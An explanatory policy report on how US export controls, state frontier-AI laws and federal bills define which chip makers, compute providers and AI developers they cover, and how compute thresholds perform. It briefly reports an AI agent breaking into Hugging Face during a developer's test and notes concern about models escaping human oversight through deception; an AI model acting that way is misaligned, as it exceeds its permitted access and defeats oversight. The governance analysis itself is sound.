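# Which AI developers, compute owners and chip makers should fall under national security rules

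## What are national security rules for AI firms, and why does it matter who is covered?

National security rules for artificial intelligence (AI) firms are the laws, regulations and executive orders by which a government tries to keep advanced AI, and the equipment for making it, out of hostile hands and under human control. Some require a firm to guard its products, report on them, or get permission before selling them abroad. Others bar everyone else from dealing with a particular firm. For each rule, officials have to decide which firms it covers, in an industry where no single company makes the whole product.

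In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, does much of this work. It writes and enforces export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people.

### From the chip to the model

The chain begins with the chip designer. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that large American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most of the specialised processors, or accelerators, on which AI models run. Governments worry that these chips will be sold to rival states. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) traces American chip controls partly to concern about what AI chips could add to adversaries' computing and military capabilities. China is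 the main case, because its policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to put commercial advances to military use. Civilian and military uses can't be told apart by the hardware, since the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system.

Most chip designers own no factories. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which one company designs the chip and others fabricate, assemble and test it. A foundry makes chips that other firms design, and an outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) company then packages them and checks that they work. Governments fear that a Chinese designer that cannot buy Nvidia's chips could design its own and have a foundry in Taiwan make them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that observers see BIS's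 2023 controls on Chinese design firms as an attempt to block that route. The makers of chipmaking machines raise the same worry, since a rival that had the machines could build its own foundries.

The finished chips go to data centre owners and cloud providers, who rent out computing time on them. Renting can let a company use chips it is barred from buying. From October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly mention rented computing. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers of AI chips, and that new data centres there served Chinese customers. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models in such places for Chinese companies raised a red flag for weapons of mass destruction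 and military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, covers the practice directly.

The last group is model developers. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model, so the first worry is theft. The others are misuse and loss of control, which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 named in some detail before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order was concerned with models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or escape human oversight through deception. Sale to rivals has become a worry with models too. The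 American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer.

The difficulty of defining who is covered varies along the AI supply chain, largely because some steps have many more firms than others. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) measured how concentrated each step is. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. One foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging, and a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. The three largest cloud companies hold 63 percent of their market. No model provider had even a fifth of usage in July 2026, though that figure comes from one routing platform and may not reflect the whole market. A rule about extreme-ultraviolet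 machines therefore hardly needs to define the covered firm, while a rule about developers has to distinguish among many firms in different countries. Of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68.

### What a rule can demand, and of whom

The export licence is the heaviest of the common duties. The seller applies, waits, and often accepts conditions that go well beyond the sale itself. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, sets such conditions for shipping certain AI chips to China. The applicant's total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment. The buyer must check who its own customers are, known as know-your-customer checks, so that unauthorised parties cannot use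 the chips remotely.

Reporting is a lighter requirement, under which the firm tells the government what it is building and perhaps what its tests found. A security duty requires a developer to protect its model weights from theft through measures such as access controls and staff vetting. Review before release gives officials time to examine a model before others get it. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump in June 2026, sets up a voluntary version with a 30-day window, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. Limits on foreign ownership keep overseas buyers from taking a stake in a sensitive firm. A government can also restrict its own investors, as the United States did in 2023 when it limited American investment in Chinese advanced chips and some Chinese AI. Finally, a government can refuse to buy from a firm or forbid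 its contractors to use the firm's products.

A covered firm has something dangerous and must guard it, report to the government and submit to review. A restricted party is a firm that the rule tries to keep away from controlled technology, by excluding it from contracts or chip supplies. A licence requirement involves both. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records that in October 2023 BIS acted against two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and said that foundries would need a licence before sending them chips. The foundries were the covered firms, and the developers were the restricted parties.

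These roles call for different boundaries. The definition of a covered firm can depend on facts that only the firm knows, such as how much computing it used on a model, because the government can ask for them. A restricted party has a strong reason to hide, and the people who must apply the rule are outsiders, such as a sales manager at a server company or a compliance officer at a cloud provider. The definition of a restricted party must therefore depend on something outsiders can check, such as a name, an address or an owner, and must still cover the firm if it changes its name.

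A company that must follow export controls can also become a target of them. Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, was a major customer of Nvidia. Like any holder of controlled American chips, it had to follow the licence rules when passing them on. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after allegations that Megaspeed had helped supply restricted chips to China, the Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist on 23 November 2026, along with six other Southeast Asian companies. Its suppliers now need a licence to sell to it.

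### Five ways of drawing the line

Numerical thresholds for AI models are usually based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Executive Order 14110 set its interim reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so it knows early whether the rule will apply. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk.

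The blacklist that caught Megaspeed is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign parties that are involved, or could become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to send them specified items. A list of names is easy to apply but can easily become outdated. The United States keeps at least three lists that matter to chip firms: the Entity List, an investment restriction list and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* uses all three to identify restricted companies. The lists are easily confused but have different effects. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 150,000 advanced chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite. None of those chips had shipped by then. Both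 companies now appear on the Pentagon's list.

A capability finding is based on what a model can do, regardless of the resources used to build it. Under Executive Order 14409, classified tests measure a model's skill at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model", as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) describes. This approach measures danger more directly than a FLOP count does, but it requires a trained model to test, so it is a poor basis for duties that should begin during development.

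The fourth way is by ownership or headquarters. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the company itself is located. Country Group D:5 is the group of countries in US export rules that are under an American arms embargo. It includes China, which matters most for AI, as well as Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Belarus. The test requires no evidence that the company has done anything wrong.

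The last method is to regulate a type of activity. An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, so the same server may need one for a missile programme but not for a hospital. Whether a licence is required then depends on what the seller knows, or ought to know, about the buyer's plans. Rules tend to combine these methods. For example, the November 2026 remote access rule applies to an activity (running a data centre), above a threshold (the amount of computing power supplied), for customers headquartered in certain places.

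### Two kinds of error

Any of these lines will misclassify some firms. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers firms that do not pose the risk. Imagine a company called Brightwater that uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a weather model that predicts rainfall from satellite data. The model cannot write a program or describe a pathogen. Yet the interim test in Executive Order 14110 counted any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so Brightwater would have had to report alongside the builders of the most capable general-purpose systems.

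A rule is under-inclusive when it misses firms that pose the risk. Suppose another invented company, Kestrel Compute, is registered in Malaysia but gets its money and instructions from a Chinese firm on the Entity List. Kestrel is not on any list because US officials have never heard of it. If the list is the only test, Kestrel can buy what its backer cannot. A list can also omit well-known firms. Changxin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it was still unlisted as of September 2025 and could buy American chipmaking equipment.

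Moving a threshold trades the risk of covering too few developers against the risk of covering too many. Adding a second test does the same, widening coverage if the tests are joined by "or" and narrowing it if they are joined by "and". California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried both. The May 2024 version covered a model if it used more than 10^26 FLOP *or* could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so that it would include capable models that later developers might train cheaply. The final version covered a model only if it passed the FLOP threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so that it would exempt models that falling prices made affordable to small firms. Either version would still have become outdated, as US export controls did in the 1990s. Those controls defined a supercomputer by its operations per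 second, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers sped up.

How much error a government should accept depends on the duty. Let *p* be the chance that a firm poses the risk, *H* the harm that the duty would prevent if it does, and *B* the burden on the firm if it does not. Covering the firm is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reporting form imposes a burden of 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm. A 2 percent chance of danger is then enough to justify the form. If a licence requirement would ruin the firm, a burden of 1,000 units, and would prevent 1,000 units of harm, the government should be at least 50 percent sure of the danger. Much of the disagreement over where to draw these lines is about *H*. Somebody who puts the harm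 at 100,000 units will accept the licence requirement at a 1 percent chance of danger, while somebody who thinks the danger is exaggerated will object even to the form.

A licence requirement can disrupt a company's business. The Wire China's *A Really Powerful Tool* (2025) describes a Singaporean company that struggled to buy American products because of the Entity List. Its lawyer, Doug Jacobson, said it was "in limbo" when he appealed to senior Commerce officials early in President Trump's first term. Jacobson was speaking for his client, and the listing may have been justified. Still, a manufacturer whose suppliers need permission for each shipment can lose its customers long before it wins an appeal. An overly broad reporting rule would have taken up only some of the company's staff time.

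Missing a firm also does more harm under some rules than others. If a reporting rule misses a developer, the government lacks only that developer's report, but if a rule meant to stop firms from buying a technology misses one buyer, that buyer can purchase it for all the rest. In September 2025, for example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to the Entity List several Chinese firms that it accused of supplying controlled chipmaking equipment to SMIC, a Chinese foundry already on the list.

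## Which AI developers do current laws and bills cover?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law covering developers of the largest AI models, with nearly the same two-step test. A firm that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must make some basic disclosures. If its revenue is also high enough, usually above $500 million a year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Most of the bills in Congress also start with a compute threshold, but they differ in how they treat revenue.

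Legislators wrote these laws primarily for safety, to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and the laws apply whether or not a foreign government is interested in the developer. They matter for national security because a security agency would want to impose some of the same duties, above all the duty to protect model weights from theft.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, supplied most of the definitions that later laws and bills use. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Brightwater, the imaginary weather forecaster, is exempt because its model is over the threshold but is not a foundation model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained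 a frontier model or started to train one, so the law can cover a firm that has nothing to sell yet. This is sensible if the concern is theft, because a spy can copy a model before its release.

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any source, so a supermarket chain with grocery sales above that amount would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. A later section discusses the problems with counting affiliates' revenue.

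Every frontier developer in California must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their unreleased model weights.

The $500 million revenue threshold came out of bargaining over SB 53. The bill at one stage defined a large developer by compute alone. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million, to avoid overburdening small startups. A later analysis by the committee (2025) lists the rise to $500 million among further changes that the bill's author made to meet opponents' concerns. Another change removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Only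 the legislature can now change California's thresholds, though a state department must recommend updates each year. The revenue test measures whether a firm can afford to comply, and nobody seems to have argued that a firm with $400 million in revenue is safer than one with $600 million.

As a result, SB 53 covers "only a handful of actors", according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, which also notes critics' worry that the thresholds create a regulatory cliff. The next section considers whether the thresholds cover the right firms.

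New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It also forbade large developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in March 2026 removed the spending test and the ban on release, and added California's revenue test of $500 million. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* groups the two states together because both use compute and revenue to separate large developers from small ones. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with the state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison, gives New York's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, while California's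 depends on the incident's severity.

Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach. In 2026, while SB 315 awaited the governor's signature, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared a federal draft with the three state measures. It found that they shared a framework of published safety plans, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and that their definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer were closely aligned. By September, Representative Lori Trahan's office was counting Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

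California's and New York's laws place duties only on developers. A cloud company that rents out the chips for a 10^26-operation training run has no duties under either law unless it trains such a model itself. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors, as CSIS points out.

### The federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has the simplest test in Congress. It sets a compute threshold, again 10^26 operations, and has no money test. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the main duty is that any developer whose systems cross the threshold must submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*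 (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has the most detailed test. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft imposed its main duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms it would have covered. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft also applied a revenue test to ordinary frontier developers, which state laws do not. A well-funded laboratory with no sales could therefore have trained frontier models without having any duties under the draft. *Congress moves at tech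 pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose next company raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

The bill that Obernolte introduced on 23 July closes the loophole at the bottom. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any entity that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer whatever its revenue. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Two higher tiers depend on money, which the bill counts over the previous 36 months and across affiliates:

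- A large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year and register with the Commerce Department.
- A very large frontier developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. It must also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety work continuously.

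Because the window is three years long, the revenue threshold for a large developer averages about $17 million a year, a small fraction of California's $500 million. Spending mainly determines which companies qualify. The bill counts money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the firm treats it in its accounts, so a company can't leave the tier by reclassifying its costs. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would be in the top tier. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

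The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This could conflict with the bill's instruction that the Under Secretary set each threshold to cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms let a firm build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have reason to lower the threshold, but Congress would have to pass another law to do so. The U.S. House of Representatives text also misprints the compute threshold as 10 × 26, which is 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure, 10^26.

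As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The supermarket chain, for example, is a large developer in California but would be an ordinary frontier developer under the federal bill unless it had spent $1 billion on AI, so it could lose its duty to keep a safety framework. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. The main change is that it would displace only weaker state laws and keep stronger ones, according to a summary she released on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which describes the summary, reported a week later that she had not yet published the bill text. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require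 disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

One of two newer, vaguer proposals is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of it on 19 November but have not yet turned it into a bill. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a floor that states may exceed, with safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a power to stop dangerous models in an emergency. It gives no compute or revenue threshold.

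Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to oversight for "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development" but doesn't specify which developers the bill would cover. Schiff's earlier writing suggests that he favors broad coverage. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require this of all of them.

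Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would define covered companies by a combination of compute, computing cost, performance in evaluations, revenue and research spending, and would exempt startups. In July 2025, Anthropic suggested financial thresholds of roughly $100 million in annual revenue *or* roughly $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital investment. The proposal deserves some caution because Anthropic is proposing rules for itself and its competitors.

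That "or" matters most for firms that spend heavily on research but earn little or nothing. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory, Larkspur, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, spent $2 billion on research in the past year and earned nothing. Anthropic's test would cover Larkspur because its spending alone is enough. New York's original test would also have covered it if over $100 million of that money went on computing for frontier models. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, Larkspur is a frontier developer but not a large one. The FRONTIER Act gives the same result, because a large developer must pass both a spending test and a revenue test, and Larkspur has twice the required spending but no revenue. Larkspur can plainly pay for compliance, so the aim of sparing firms that can't is no reason to treat it leniently.

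| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test | "And" or "or" | Who may change the numbers | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $500 million a year | Single test | Legislature | Safety framework; transparency and incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Above 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $500 million a year | Single test | Legislature | As in California, plus registration | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
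| SB 315 (Illinois) | Closely aligned with California's | Large: revenue test, closely aligned with California's | Single test | Legislature | Safety framework; transparency and incident reports | Passed in 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Above 10^26 operations | None | Does not arise | Congress | Energy Department testing before release | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | None | Does not arise | Commerce, upwards only | Transparency and incident reports | Not passed; Trahan revising |
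| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Above 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million; AI spending of at least $1 billion | And | Commerce, upwards only | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration | Not passed; Trahan revising |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Above 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: revenue above $5 billion; AI spending of at least $10 billion | And | Commerce, upwards only | Continuous assessment by a licensed body | Not passed; Trahan revising |
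| SAFE AI Act | None announced | None announced | Open | Open | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Outline only |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Federal oversight of advanced AI development | Announced 3 December 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes, figure left open | Revenue of roughly $100 million a year; research or capital spending of roughly $1 billion a year | Or | Open | Publish and follow a development framework | A developer's own proposal |

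None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where, Lau and colleagues report, Democrats will hold both chambers.

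### Guarding the weights and stopping a release

The duty in the state laws most useful to a government worried about espionage is the duty to publish a plan for protecting model weights. Both California's law and the FRONTIER Act impose it only on large developers. Larkspur would not need to publish a plan, even though a foreign intelligence service might very much want its model. Ordinary frontier developers have to report some thefts, but the two texts define a reportable incident differently. In California, unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign state would not count. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, and developers must report any unauthorised access to the weights, or removal of them, within 72 hours.

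Officials cannot block a release under any of these duties. A California developer can publish an alarming report and still release the model, as long as the report is honest and the developer follows its own framework. New York came closest to limiting releases, with a ban that it dropped in March 2026.

Several federal proposals go further. Hawley and Blumenthal would make government testing a condition of going to market, as would the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release for a review of up to 30 days, which the government could extend by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model,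 but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline. The act would make the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 compulsory.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not require routine review before release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This power would apply to every frontier developer, with no financial threshold. Larkspur would not have to write a safety framework, but the Secretary could still order it to stop using its model, even inside the company.

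The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would create a narrower shutdown power. It measures training by the cost of computing instead of the number of operations. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system if its training would cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down these systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so.

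Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill would probably not have covered that incident. It applies only to systems that a company offers to third parties and only to incidents outside structured testing, but the agent used an unreleased model and the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests. A revenue test tied to one product would also miss a new model, because the model has no sales from the previous year. The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems by covering a developer from the start of training and by including internal use.

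### Universities, open models, fine-tuners and foreign laboratories

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor California's SB 53 exempts universities. New York's legislature wrote an exemption in 2025 for accredited colleges and universities, but only for their academic research. Few universities have the computers for a training run of 10^26 operations. If a big university did one, SB 53's revenue test, read literally, would make it a large frontier developer like OpenAI, because it can take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. Under the FRONTIER Act, the university would also have to spend $1 billion on AI within three years to reach the large tier. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no revenue or spending test, so it would treat the university like any company.

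Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, are covered on the same terms as other developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, and releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification that requires a new transparency report. The duty to protect weights applies only to weights the developer has not published, so the bill does not forbid open release. A shutdown order is harder to reconcile with open release. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't switch off their copies, so an order to that developer from the Secretary of Commerce or anyone else could not recall them.

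Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its behaviour or add skills, can bring a firm over the threshold. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by reward), the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

The answer is less obvious when one firm fine-tunes another's model. Suppose a small company downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^23 of its own, a two-thousandth as much. California's law fairly clearly excludes the company, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The FRONTIER Act is more ambiguous. It counts the original training run towards the model's total, and it defines a frontier developer as an entity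 that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. A court could take that quantity to mean the company's own computing, as in California, or the model's total. The first reading fits the sponsors' promise to leave startups alone, and a clause like California's would remove the ambiguity.

The narrow reading could leave out a firm that removes the safety training from a frontier model so that it will help with a weapon, because this may take very little computing. Other state laws have covered modifiers directly. MultiState cites Colorado's SB 205, on discrimination by AI systems, which extended a developer's obligations to anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a system. A frontier law could do the same, but it would have to distinguish dangerous modifications from the thousands of harmless ones.

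Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act contains a nationality test, so both can cover foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, applies to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", a standard phrase in American law that includes trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese laboratory that trained a model above the threshold and offered it to American customers would legally be a frontier developer and would have to file the same reports as Google. A fine would be hard to collect if the laboratory had no office, staff or bank account in the United States. Export controls differ from both measures because they treat a Chinese laboratory as a restricted party rather than a covered developer.

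## Do thresholds pick out the developers that matter?

Compute thresholds identify the leading laboratories fairly reliably, but they miss developers that build capable models with little compute, and they cover some companies whose large models are not especially capable. Thresholds based on spending or revenue produce different errors. How much the errors matter depends on the purpose of the rule. Thresholds work much better for a rule meant to watch the newest systems, whose risks nobody understands yet, than for one meant to control every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as help with a biological weapon.

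*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, says thresholds are often imperfect but necessary. It advises policymakers to be ready to replace a threshold's metric as well as change its value.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

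Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the computer performs about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training it also works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations.

The word "active" matters because many models use a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

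6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest open-weight models of its day, but its main training run used about a third of the computation needed to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, and about a thirtieth of that needed to reach the 10^26 in the American laws.

The calculation can easily go wrong. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no policy explained how to count a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and putting that figure into the formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold. But the chips never performed most of those operations, because only a small part of the model processed each token. A law that counts the computing power a developer used should therefore include only the parameters used for each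 token.

Outsiders often lack the data to calculate how much compute was used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large training runs, uses the model's parameter count and the amount of training data where developers publish them, or the number of chips and how long they ran. Where it has neither, it estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. That guess is circular, because the purpose of measuring compute was to predict performance. A regulator can avoid the problem by requiring developers to provide their own records.

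### Compute as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for using compute. Most of its writers work at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group. The paper argues that models generally become more capable as developers use more compute to train them, and that a frontier developer can't cut its compute much without losing performance. Compute is also measured as a number, so two regulators with the same records should reach the same answer. A developer that knows the figure in advance can secure its computers against theft in time, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards against a cloud provider's billing records. Finally, a training run near the frontier costs millions of dollars, so the threshold spares university researchers and small companies without a special exemption.

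They conclude that passing the threshold should lead to a closer look, such as an evaluation of what the model can do, but should not count as proof of danger. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats capability tests as a supplement to compute and calls it misguided to argue over which is better. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, for now prefer compute thresholds, ideally paired with capability tests, to thresholds based on the developer's characteristics.

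Hooker thinks compute thresholds are shortsighted. She led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in the outcome, but her objections are technical and anyone can check them. She writes that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Researchers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next word, but they are much worse at predicting which skills it will gain, and many of their scaling studies rest on fewer than 100 models. Fixed cut-offs work for blood alcohol or birth weight, where the pattern hardly changes from year to year, but the relationship between compute and performance changes constantly.

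She also gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. These comparisons don't show that compute has stopped mattering, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about twice as many as training a model with 176 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Even so, some of the improvement came from better data and training methods, which a count of operations leaves out.

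Her point about prediction is harder to answer. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as proteins. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it by a factor of six without appearing to be more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. If nobody can predict which skills models gain at which scale, passing a threshold is poor evidence that a model is dangerous, but it may still be enough reason to ask for a report. Pistillo and colleagues claim only that, so they disagree with her less than it seems.

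### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, a capability that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, a three-fold improvement each year would reduce the requirement to 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. A six-fold improvement each year would reduce it to 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would therefore cover the first developer to build such a model but miss later developers who matched it with fewer operations.

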